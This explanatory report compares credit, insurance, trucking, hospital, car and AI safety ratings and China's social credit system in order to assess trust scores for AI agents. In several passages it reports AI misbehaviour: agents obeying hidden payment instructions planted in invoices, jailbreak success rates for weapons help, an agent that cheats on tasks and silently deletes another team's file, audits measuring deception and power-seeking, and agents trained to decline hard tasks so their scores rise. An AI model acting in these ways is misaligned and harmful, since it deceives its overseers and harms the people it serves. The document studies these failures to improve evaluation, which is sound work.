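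The scale also lets a lender change its model without changing its cutoffs. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes a way to fit a new score to the range of an old one, so that the base score corresponds to the same odds and the same number of points doubles them. An operator replacing one agent score with another would need a similar conversion, and would first have to know what odds the old score represented.

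### People whom the score describes badly

About 17% of the people in the Federal Reserve's sample had neither of the two commercial scores it examined, mostly because they had no credit accounts. A missing score is different from a bad one, although a lender may refuse an applicant for either.

Some scores were also too high or too low for whole groups. Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, because their short credit records looked like those of young people, who tend to repay worse. Black borrowers repaid worse, on average, than others with the same score. The Federal Reserve lacked data on wealth and employment that might explain the gap. Within every group, people with higher scores still repaid better, so the score ranked people usefully.

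Credit records also contain mistakes. In a study reported to Congress in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had 1,001 people review their credit reports. About one in five got at least one error corrected, and about one in 20 might have been able to borrow more cheaply as a result.

Complaints are a poor substitute for a study like that because the total can't show how many credit reports are wrong. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), another US agency, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The credit bureaus attract more of these complaints than any other companies. The agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system.

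### What happened at 620

American mortgage lenders long treated a FICO score of 620 as a dividing line, which let economists compare loans on either side of it. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so their loans should go bad about equally often.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied subprime loans that lenders had bundled and sold to investors. Among loans with little documentation, those just above the credit score cutoff were easier to sell, and they defaulted about 10–25% *more* often than those just below it. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

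Bubb and Kaufman (2011) disputed the explanation. They had earlier found that defaults also jumped at 620 in a sample of loans where the share sold to investors did not. They argued that lenders had adopted the cutoff themselves, because extra checks cost about the same for every borrower but are more worthwhile for risky ones. Keys and colleagues replied that this evidence mixed different kinds of loan. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) again found that the prospect of selling loans affected the screening of low-documentation subprime loans.

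In both explanations, lenders check less above the line, and an agent gate could easily create the same pattern. If staff review every payment by an agent that scores 69 and none by one that scores 71, more of the second agent's bad payments will probably get through. The cutoff formula assumes that an action's chance of going well doesn't depend on which side of the line it falls. That assumption fails once people check less above the line, so an operator has to measure outcomes after review as well as before it.

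### Reusing credit records for car insurance

Insurers in the United States use credit records to predict how much a driver will claim, rather than whether a borrower will repay. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) examined whether this works, using policies from five firms that together had 27% of the car insurance market in 2000. It divided customers into ten equal groups by score.

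For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring group as on the highest. After the FTC accounted for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. The difference came mostly from low scorers making more claims rather than bigger ones. A separate industry claims database also showed higher costs for people with lower scores, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of the insurers' own data.

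Credit records help predict insurance claims, which is evidence that a record of conduct in one area can predict outcomes in another. Insurers took many of the facts behind the lending score and fitted new weights to insurance claims, rather than reusing the score itself. An agent designer who wanted to use a record of reading files to predict payments would also have to fit new weights, using data on payment outcomes.

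The prediction was also weak for any one driver. The lowest-scoring group had more than twice the collision claim rate of the highest-scoring group, but that was still only 12 claims a year for every hundred cars, so most of its drivers made no claim in a given year. An insurer can accept this because it spreads its losses over many customers.

The FTC also could not explain why the scores worked. Careful people might look after both their money and their cars, or people short of money might claim for small dents that others would pay for themselves. The FTC tested one idea, that low scorers spend less on maintenance, by comparing cars of different ages. The ratio between the lowest and highest groups was 1.81 for the oldest cars and 1.68 for the newest, so poor maintenance could explain only a small part of the difference between the groups. A correlation without a known cause may vanish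 when circumstances change. In the six months after the main study period, the link between score and cost became much flatter for collision claims, though not for theft and similar losses.

Using the scores raised the predicted cost of Black customers by 10% and Hispanic customers by 4.2%, and lowered it for white and Asian customers. When the FTC accounted for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases were still 8.9% and 3.5%, and it concluded that the scores acted only slightly as a proxy for race. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of playing down its own findings on race. The two sides were partly answering different questions, because a score can predict claims within every group and still make one group pay more.

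The FTC knew only the average income of each customer's neighbourhood. *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?* (Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum, 2017) used the incomes of individual households insured by one company and found no sign that the scores were merely a proxy for income. That strengthens the case that credit records predict claims, though it doesn't settle whether insurers should use them.

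### Credit checks in hiring

There is much less evidence for using credit scores in hiring. In *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues (2012) compared employees' FICO scores with ratings from their supervisors. Employees with higher scores were rated as doing better work and helping colleagues more, but the scores did not predict misconduct, which is a common reason for employers to run credit checks. In *Do Job Applicant Credit Histories Predict Performance Appraisal Ratings or Termination Decisions?*, Bryan and Palmer (2012) studied financial services staff in one large organisation and found that credit histories predicted neither appraisal ratings nor terminations.

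Such studies include only people who got the job, so they can miss a difference between those people and rejected applicants. Even so, an employer has far less reason than a lender or an insurer to rely on a credit record.

Several US states have restricted employers' credit checks on job applicants, and the results suggest that removing a weak signal does not always help. Ballance, Clifford and Shoag (2020), in *No More Credit Score*, found that employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but employers began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers did relatively worse. Bartik and Nelson, in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary job losses among newly hired Black workers by 4 points. They attribute this mainly to interviews and other ways of judging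 applicants being less accurate for Black applicants than for white ones.

An operator who discards an agent's trust score will likewise rely on something else, perhaps the developer's reputation or one impressive demonstration, so discarding the score is an improvement only if its replacement is better.

### Reasons, disputes and the courts

American lenders who refuse an application must give the main reasons if the applicant asks. A points formula makes this fairly easy, because the lender can look up which facts lost the applicant the most points. People can also dispute an entry in their credit report, and the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days. The FTC describes a model insurance law, adopted by many states by 2006, that bars insurers from refusing cover or raising a price solely because of credit information and requires them to recalculate the price after a correction.

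In Europe, two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have extended these protections. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people and produces scores but leaves lending decisions to banks. The court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law forbids such decisions, with some exceptions, so a bureau can't avoid responsibility by arguing that only the bank makes the decision.

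An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that she was entitled to know which of her data the credit firm had used and how. It might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. A firm that considers the details a trade secret must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

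These rights belong to people, not software. If someone else's gate blocks an agent, its operator may have no right to a reason. Still, a requirement to explain what would have changed the decision would suit agents well. "This agent would have passed if it had resisted 60% of planted instructions instead of 35%" is far more useful to a developer than a score of 0.74.

SCHUFA has since introduced a score that people can calculate themselves. SCHUFA adds up points for twelve criteria to give a total from 100 to 999, instead of the earlier percentage. The new score will replace six scores for different industries, such as banking and telecommunications. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, about 25% of the businesses that used those scores have switched, and the rest have until the end of 2028.

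People can add up their own score under the new formula, but some still find it puzzling. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints from people whose rating dropped when the system changed, although their finances had not. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common the problem is, and someone with ample funds may still be unreliable at paying bills. But knowing how many points people lose for moving house doesn't explain why moving should count. A new section of Germany's data protection act, prompted by the SCHUFA ruling and in force from November 2026, sets rules for transparency and for the data that scores may use.

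In the United States, by contrast, a CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removes one protection, liability for disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies the same criteria to everyone but one group does much worse under them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law.

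In September 2026 the US housing finance regulator let all mortgage lenders use VantageScore, a rival to FICO, as Sinnock reported in *Pulte* (2026). The National Consumers League's *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (2026), a letter to Congress from consumer groups, objects that the three big bureaus own VantageScore, and so control both the data and the score that is supposed to bring competition. A company that sells agents and also issues their trust scores would have a more direct conflict of interest than the bureaus do.

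### How far the comparison with agents holds

The same method works wherever someone can name the event to be predicted. For agents A and B, which tied at 80, suppose the event is handling an invoice without obeying a hidden payment line. If one invoice in 1,000 contains such a line, the odds are about 1,540 to 1 for agent A and 4,999 to 1 for agent B. On the scale worked out above, agent A scores 699 and agent B 733. On invoices that do contain a hidden line, the scores drop to 469 and 527. Each score measures the odds of this one event on a given set of invoices, not trust in general.

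Credit scoring also had an agreed outcome to predict. Lenders disagree about whether being 60 days late should count, but they all want to be repaid. With agents, one company may worry about leaked data and another about a wrong refund. Some failures, such as a subtly false report, may never be detectable from the logs. An issuer that sells both companies the same score has to decide whose failures count, which again requires choosing weights.

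Another obstacle is collecting enough failures to fit a model. The Federal Reserve cites a traditional rule of thumb that a lender needs at least 1,500 bad loans, though some experts accept 300. If an agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, a shop that pays 40 refunds a day would need about 100 years to collect 1,500 failures and about 20 years to collect 300.

Agents have a large advantage here because thousands of shops can run copies of the same agent. With 10,000 shops, the 1,500 failures would accumulate in about four days. An evaluator can also give an agent 10,000 test invoices, and a bank cannot test a borrower on that scale. To pool their records, however, the shops would have to define and report failures in the same way, and their agents would need similar instructions, tools and permissions. A credit bureau for agents would be most useful if it collected outcomes in this way, but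 what AGTP-TRUST standardises so far is the score.

Copies of an agent are also more likely than borrowers to fail together. A lender can accept one bad loan in 50 if the interest on the other 49 covers the loss, and outside a recession most borrowers get into trouble separately. But a planted instruction that fools one copy of an agent may fool all of them at once, so an average failure rate that looks acceptable can still lead to ruinous losses in a single day.

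Credit scoring relies on the subject staying the same, which is the hardest condition to replace when scoring agents. A borrower's habits may change over 18 months, but the borrower is still the same person, and their record on old debts still helps predict how they will handle new ones. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight while its name, permissions and score remain. SCHUFA's customers complained that their scores had changed when they themselves hadn't, whereas an updated agent can change while its score stays the same. Nobody may notice the change until a payment goes wrong.

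## Safety ratings for carriers, hospitals, cars and AI models

Lenders want to know whether a borrower will repay, but a trucking regulator has to consider tired drivers, worn brakes, alcohol and leaking chemicals. Hospitals, cars and AI models can also cause harm in many ways. Some raters publish one overall result, while others publish separate results, and several have changed their methods after disputes over how to combine the results.

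### Seven percentiles for each trucking company

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck and bus companies in the United States, uses a scoring system to decide which of them to warn, inspect or investigate first. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), the system's manual, lists seven categories: unsafe driving, crashes, working hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness, which covers licences, training and health. In each category, the software ranks a company against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes, and gives it a percentile from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

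A company gets an alert in a category if its percentile reaches a threshold, or if investigators found a serious violation there in the past 12 months. FMCSA doesn't average the seven percentiles, so a company with excellent brakes can still get an alert for speeding. FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023) found that companies with an alert in at least one category had a crash rate 61% higher than companies with none.

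FMCSA keeps its categories separate when it chooses what to investigate, but combines results when it decides whether a company may stay on the road. After a full investigation, it rates the company on up to six factors and counts the bad results. The rule is close to a veto. Two unsatisfactory factors make the whole company unsatisfactory, however good the other four are, and so does one unsatisfactory factor together with more than two middling ones. A company rated unsatisfactory must improve within weeks or stop operating.

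### A proposal to estimate overall safety

Congress ordered a review of the scoring system in 2015. In the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a panel of experts judged the existing system defensible, but recommended that FMCSA develop a statistical model of each carrier's overall safety and adopt it if it worked well. The model is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of their answers to exam questions of varying difficulty. For trucking companies, the model would estimate an unobserved level of safety from the pattern of their violations.

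In the standard version, the probability that an inspector finds a given violation is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how unsafe the company is, b is the value of θ at which the violation has a 50% probability, and a is how closely the violation is related to overall safety. If a is 2, the probability rises from 12% for a company one unit below b to 88% for a company one unit above it. If a is 0.2, it rises only from 45% to 55%, so the violation is weak evidence of how unsafe the company is. The data determine each a, so no official has to decide how many points to assign to a broken light.

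FMCSA built and tested the model but decided not to use it. The model tended to flag small companies with few inspections and little time on the road. Its assessment of unsafe driving did not adjust for mileage or fleet size, and the companies it flagged for unsafe driving had much lower crash rates than those flagged by the existing system. Each run took four weeks instead of two days. Companies could not calculate their own results, because the model works only on all companies at once, and they could not see which violations had hurt their results or what to fix.

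The finding about small companies is weak evidence against the new model. When FMCSA applied the existing system's comparison groups and minimum-data rules to the new model, the two methods gave similar results. A different version might have adjusted for mileage as well. The tests also don't settle whether companies have one underlying level of safety. The stronger objections are practical. A company can't do much about a bad score if it can't find out the reason for it, and the new model didn't make up for this by being better at identifying dangerous companies.

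Most industry groups that commented agreed with FMCSA. The Truck Safety Coalition, which campaigns for stricter rules, suggested running the model alongside the existing system as an extra check.

### What FMCSA changed instead

The work on the model still influenced FMCSA's revised method, set out in *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024). A factor analysis showed that drug and alcohol violations tended to go with unsafe driving, so FMCSA merged those two categories. It also split vehicle maintenance into faults a driver could notice on a walk round the truck and faults only a mechanic would be likely to find.

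The merger is reasonable because inspectors rarely record drug and alcohol violations, and companies with an alert in that category had 5.51 crashes per 100 vehicles, barely above the national rate of 5.00. Companies with an alert in the merged category had 10.63. But Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the merger could dilute drug and alcohol violations and make it harder to find the companies responsible. Similarly, an operator who merges two dimensions of an agent's conduct because they are correlated could miss an agent that is bad at only one of them.

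FMCSA also simplified its severity weights. The current system rates each violation from 1 to 10, and the revised one uses only 1 or 2. Several trucking groups complained that the shorter scale could not separate serious violations from minor ones. FMCSA replied that recording whether a violation occurred matters more than giving it a customised weight, because badly run companies have violations of many kinds. It tested three simplified scales, and the companies identified by the 1-or-2 scale had the highest crash rate. This result is useful for designing an agent score only if an AI agent's faults also tend to occur together, and the evidence for that is mixed.

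Inspectors sometimes record one problem under several codes, much as AgentPex can count one breach under two rules. The revised system therefore sorts 959 violations into 116 groups and counts the underlying problem once. It also sets stricter alert thresholds for categories more closely linked to crashes. According to FMCSA, an ordinary company gets a maintenance alert at the 80th percentile, but a driver fitness or hazardous materials alert only at the 90th.

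In FMCSA's tests, the combined changes gave alerts to 3% more companies, and the crash rate among companies with alerts was 10% higher, at 7.77 per 100 vehicles. This is a modest improvement, since a system can easily add alerts by flagging safer companies. Drivers have not yet benefited. The June 2026 manual still uses the seven old categories, and FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* describes the overhaul as still pending.

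States differ in how often they inspect trucks and what they record, and the American Trucking Associations argued that scores often reflect where a company operates rather than how safely it operates. FMCSA tried a model that adjusted for this but concluded that it did not help identify high-risk companies, and the complaint remains unresolved. An agent that works under close monitoring could likewise have a worse record than an identical agent whose mistakes nobody logs.

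### Hospital stars and weights that moved

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public health insurance programme for older people, began giving hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars in 2016. At first, it used a statistical model related to the one that FMCSA later declined. CMS sorted dozens of measures into seven groups, such as deaths, safety and patients' experience. In each group, the model estimated a hospital's underlying quality from measures that tended to rise and fall together. CMS then took a weighted average of these estimates and converted it to stars.

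CMS calculated the weights within each group from the data, so the weights could change when the data did. In the safety group, a measure that combines several kinds of complication had received most of the weight, but in 2018 most of it shifted to complications after hip and knee replacements. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would fall from five stars to three, investigated the formula and complained. CMS postponed the new ratings.

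Since 2021, CMS has taken a simple average of the measures within each group. It also merged three small groups, leaving five, and began comparing hospitals with others that report on the same number of groups. Safety now makes up 22% of the total. A hospital that reports all eight safety measures can work out that each makes up 2.75%, regardless of other hospitals' results. However, a measure of rare events at a small hospital, where chance has a large effect, counts as much as one based on thousands of patients. The earlier model could give less weight to imprecise results.

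Averaging also lets a hospital with poor safety earn five stars by doing well on everything else. From 2026, CMS limits hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety to four stars. From 2027, it will instead take one star from every hospital in that quarter that has more than one. Unlike AgentAudit's cap on individual tasks, both rules apply to the final rating, so later averaging can't undo them.

### Minimum results for each star on a car

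Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, had the opposite problem from CMS. Before 2009 it gave cars separate star ratings for protecting adults, children and pedestrians, so carmakers could advertise five stars for adults and leave out a poor result for pedestrians. Euro NCAP replaced the three ratings with one overall rating that depends on every area. This is a good argument for a single number, because a seller who can choose from a full profile will quote the best part.

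The overall rating depends on minimum scores in each area, not on an average. Under the rules for 2023 to 2025, a car needed at least 80% for adult occupants, 80% for children, 70% for pedestrians and cyclists, and 70% for technology such as automatic braking to earn five stars. Each lower star level had its own minimums. A car with 65% for technology and 95% in the other three areas could not earn five stars, even if it raised its score for adult occupants.

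The Fiat Punto shows how much the minimums can matter. In 2017 it scored 51% for protecting adults, 43% for children, 52% for pedestrians and 0% for safety technology. The average of these scores is 36.5%, but Euro NCAP gave the car no stars. The same generation of Punto had earned five stars for adult protection in 2005. Fiat had kept selling it while the tests became harder, so a buyer comparing the two ratings would also have needed to know their dates.

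In 2026 Euro NCAP reorganised its tests around the stages of an accident: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after the crash. The new tests cover details such as whether common controls have physical buttons and whether electric door handles work after a collision. For each star level, a car must still reach a minimum result in each area. Crash protection now includes both occupants and pedestrians who are hit, so points for one can make up for the other unless a separate minimum prevents it. Anyone who sets minimums for dimensions of an agent's conduct must also decide where each dimension begins and ends, because results can offset each other only within a dimension.

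Star ratings are also related to injury risk in real crashes. In 2010, Swedish researchers led by Anders Kullgren found that the risk of a fatal injury was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, though with a wide margin of error. A single rating can therefore be useful to a buyer who will never read the test reports.

### Ratings of AI companies and models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts reviewed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The overall grade is an average across the areas, so it can hide a low grade in one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind got a C, but no company got more than a D for the institute's founding concern,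 existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than people.

A company's grade is also a poor guide to any one of its models. Google DeepMind's C, for example, would not help an operator choose among Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, rates models separately and includes a test of how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

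Gray Swan reports its 17 benchmarks separately. The table shows three of them for the newest OpenAI and Google models with results on all three. The first two columns show the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
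| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These three models come in the same order on every test, so any weighted average would rank them that way too, whatever the weights. A single ranking therefore loses nothing, but a single *score* would still be hard to interpret because the columns measure different things. An attacker can try more than once, and if attempts succeed independently at a rate of 1.4%, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 51%. A cheating rate of 1.4% would be much less alarming to a company whose agent does one job a day.

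The cheating rate is itself an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. An agent that cheated in every run of this scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, the same as one that cheated in 4% of runs of every scenario. The first agent would be safe away from shared storage, but the second would need supervision everywhere.

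Automated audits produce another kind of summary. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one AI model poses as users and tries to draw bad conduct out of the model under test, and another model scores the conversations. *When No Benchmark Exists* counts 38 scores and notes that Petri's developers regard them as informative only in relative terms. They can show that one model deceives users more than another, but not how often either would do so in real use. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it nevertheless condensed audit results into a single chart of "overall misaligned behavior", which covered deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and other faults. Such a chart can help a developer see whether a new model is better than the last, but it is a poor basis for a pass-or-fail decision with a fixed cutoff.

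SimpleAudit, the tool the paper introduces, produces one score. A judge model rates the severity of each scenario from 0, for a critical failure, to 4, and the tool rescales the average to 0–100. It also reports the share of scenarios with a critical failure, because the average can hide them. With eight scenarios, a model with seven perfect results and one critical failure scores 87.5, the same as a model with four perfect results and four that are one step below perfect. When the researchers compared two models for a Norwegian public body, which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and on whether they looked at the average or the critical failures.

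The choice of judge can matter as much as the formula. The smallest judge model in the study gave a low-severity or passing label to 44% of the cases that the strongest judge rated serious, compared with about 10% for the two larger local models. Reporting critical failures separately is a good safeguard only if the judge detects them.

### An average of 0.61 and a weakness of −0.85

A September 2026 benchmark shows how an average can hide a weakness. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on risky conversations with Chinese teenagers. A judge model scored each conversation from 2, for a safe and helpful response, to −2, for clearly helping with something dangerous. One part of the benchmark has 100 four-turn conversations, ten for each of ten ways a risk can build up. In one of these ways, the teenager befriends the model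 and then appeals to its loyalty or asks it to keep a secret.

GLM-4-9B averaged 0.61 across all 100 conversations but −0.85 on its two weakest types. GLM-4-32B, the best model overall, averaged 1.31 but scored negative in six of the ten conversations that relied on a relationship. InternLM2.5-20B led the benchmark's single-question tests, but its responses made the risk worse on 12 of 15 questions about in-person meetings with strangers, people from the internet or unfamiliar adults.

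As with the minimum rule, chance accounts for some of the gap, because each type has only ten conversations. If GLM-4-9B handled all ten types equally well, chance alone would typically put its lowest two about 0.6 below its average. The gap was 1.46, so it very probably has real weaknesses. The median gap for the 13 models was 0.73, not much more than chance would produce. Wang and colleagues' pooled results are better evidence of real weaknesses. Appeals to a relationship led to negative scores 70% of the time, compared with 32% for requests that turned protective information to harmful ends.

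The absolute scores may be too harsh. A person rescored 150 of the responses and conversations and disagreed with the judge on 40. In 38 of those, the judge had given the lower score. Harsh scoring would matter a great deal to an operator who wanted to block every model that scored below zero, but much less to one who wanted to know what to fix first.

### What organisations do to raise their ratings

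Ratings give organisations a reason to improve, but the formula affects where they put their effort. Agent A's developer could lift its average from 80 to 83 by raising the three strong marks from 95 to 99 and ignoring the weak one. If the rating required at least 60 on every dimension, the developer would have to improve how the agent handles planted instructions, even if that took far more effort.

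Car tests provide some of the best evidence that companies improve what raters measure and may stop there. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers responded by making cars that protected drivers better in these crashes. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn the top rating for the passenger's side. The institute then began rating that side too.

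A company can also make a product less safe after it has been rated. The Renault Zoe earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2013. Renault later replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. Euro NCAP tested the car again in 2021 under tougher rules and gave it no stars.

Hospitals and surgeons can improve their results by choosing healthier patients. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues studied New York and Pennsylvania, which published death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. They found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. The published rates took patients' condition into account, but doctors can see risks that the adjustment misses. A developer could similarly raise an agent's success rate by training it to decline difficult tasks, so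 a rating needs to record what the agent refused as well as what it completed.

Self-reported data are often the easiest part of a rating to change. American nursing homes used to report their own staffing levels for Medicare's star ratings. After CMS began using payroll records in 2018, it cut the staffing rating of almost 1,400 homes to one star because they had too few registered nurses or could not prove otherwise. Trucking ratings have a similar weakness. FMCSA adjusts for mileage, which companies report themselves, because a truck that drives further has more chances to crash. It plans to raise the limit for this adjustment from 200,000 to 250,000 miles per truck a year. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety warned that companies could gain by overstating their mileage. FMCSA kept the change and defended its figures for high-mileage companies, but did not say how it would catch exaggeration.

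For AI agents, the equivalent of payroll records is a log that the developer can't edit. Hidden tests also help. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and out of training data, which makes it harder for developers to raise a score by training on the answers. But it also publishes what each benchmark measures, so developers can still concentrate on those 17 subjects and neglect others. An operator with a particular worry, such as invoices with hidden payment lines, would benefit from writing some private tests of its own.

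## Social credit: penalties in one area for conduct in another

China's social credit system is a collection of programmes in which authorities record whether people, companies and government bodies obey the law and keep their contracts, and reward or penalise them for it. Misconduct in one area can lead to penalties in others. A person who refuses to obey a court judgment, for example, may be unable to fly, ride the fastest trains, take out a loan or run a company. By comparison, a trucking company with an unsatisfactory safety rating may have to stop running trucks, but the rating doesn't prevent its owner from flying.

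China has no score for every citizen that decides all of this, though many people outside the country think it does. Horsley made this point in 2018 in *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real*. *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), from the German research institute MERICS, reached the same conclusion using a database of about 2,500 official documents. The misunderstanding has some basis. In late 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it would explore a system of personal integrity scores, and some cities were already trying them, according to Brussee, in *China’s social credit score*. By 2019 the central authorities had made clear that cities could not use scores to penalise people.

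Foreign accounts often confuse four different things:

| Part | Who runs it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and regulators | A yes-or-no listing for a specific offence |
| Joint punishment | Several agencies, by agreement | Restrictions from all of them on anyone listed |
| City schemes | Some local governments | A points total or grade |
| Private scores | Companies such as Ant Financial | A customer score, used for perks and easier credit |

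Only the city schemes and the private companies compute scores. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a Stanford research centre's summary of a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, counts city schemes in 19 of about 330 cities. The best-known private score is Sesame Credit, from Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It uses customers' shopping and financial histories. In 2015 China's central bank let Sesame Credit and seven other companies seek licences as credit bureaus, but Horsley reports that none qualified.

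### How Rongcheng scored its residents

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, ran one of the most closely watched schemes. South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system* describes it as it was in early 2019. Every adult resident, including migrant workers, started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways. People gained points for giving blood, volunteering, reporting counterfeit goods or bringing investment to the city. They lost points for evading tax or breaking traffic rules, family planning policies or contracts. Each person's total determined their grade, from AAA down to D.

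Residents rated AAA got free medical check-ups, 30 cubic metres of free water a year, 300 yuan (about $45) off their heating bills and better terms on bank loans. Those rated D lost access to government subsidies, could not apply for government jobs or bid for government contracts, and faced limits on borrowing. A senior employee at the city's hospital said that applicants needed at least an A for a permanent job at a public institution and at least a B for contract work, such as security work. A driver with enough traffic offences could therefore lose the chance of a hospital job.

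In one village, a resident collected the data with pen and paper and added up the totals on an old calculator. A man who spent eight hours putting up a basketball hoop got 2 points, and another who donated a 3,000-yuan television got 30, so the television counted for as much as 15 eight-hour days of work. Two villagers got 10 points each for having a son in the army, which was their sons' conduct rather than their own. Nobody in the village lost any points in the first year.

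The scheme could also be harsh. In 2018 Rongcheng added rules for petitioners, people who appeal to higher authorities when local officials don't help them. One rule took away 10 points for repeatedly complaining online "in spite". A man named Gao, who wanted help with his mother's long-running medical dispute, was penalized under this rule 95 times in three weeks. He lost 950 points and was put in grade D. Earning the points back by putting up basketball hoops would take 475 days.

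Liu and Rona-Tas examined the 2019 rules of a city they call Meritown. Of its 389 rules, 124 rewarded conduct and 265 punished it. As SCCEI points out, a person earned 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering and lost 50 for abusing a family member, so one could cancel the other. Meritown also had something like AgentAudit's cap, which can make a score safer or more oppressive depending on which offences trigger it. For 71 severe offences, the city lowered a person's grade directly, so a drunk-driving conviction took someone from AAA to B. But political offences were the largest group of severe offences, at 25%, and 67% of the political offences involved petitioning local government, which is legal.

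The rules also favored urban residents over rural ones. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties but could earn only 6% of the rewards, while urban residents faced 12% of the penalties and could earn 48% of the rewards.

Rongcheng has since dropped the penalties. Under a 2021 revision, Brussee writes, residents must apply to take part, and the city can only give rewards. Few people have joined the remaining city schemes, which MERICS compares to airline loyalty programmes. About 5% of residents had activated an account in Xiamen, 1.5% in Wuhu and 15% in Hangzhou.

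### From an unpaid debt to a refused ticket

Blacklists have had much more force than scores. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum told the South China Morning Post that the scores were propaganda to promote trustworthiness, and that the blacklists were the real enforcement tool.

The best-known blacklist belongs to the Supreme People's Court, which launched it in 2013. *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (China Justice Observer, 2018) explains that someone who disobeys a court order, such as an order to repay a loan, goes on the list only if they have also behaved dishonestly. The list mainly targets people who can pay but repeatedly refuse (China Daily, 2016). The court publishes each listed person's name and part of their identity card number (Cao, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, 2026).

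When a debtor under court restrictions tries to buy a plane ticket, the airline uses his identity number to refuse the sale. Li (2019) lists other kinds of travel that courts can forbid to debtors, including soft sleepers on ordinary trains, all G-series high-speed trains, first class on D-series trains and the better cabins on ships. The debtor can still take a hard sleeper or a second-class seat on a D-series train. The South China Morning Post's *China's high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs* reports that the restrictions also cover loans, credit cards and posts as a company director or senior executive.

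The airline and the bank only need to know that his number is on the list. Nobody converts the debt into points. This is joint punishment, in which agencies enforce one another's findings. Horsley quotes the official slogan, "whoever violates the rules somewhere shall be restricted everywhere".

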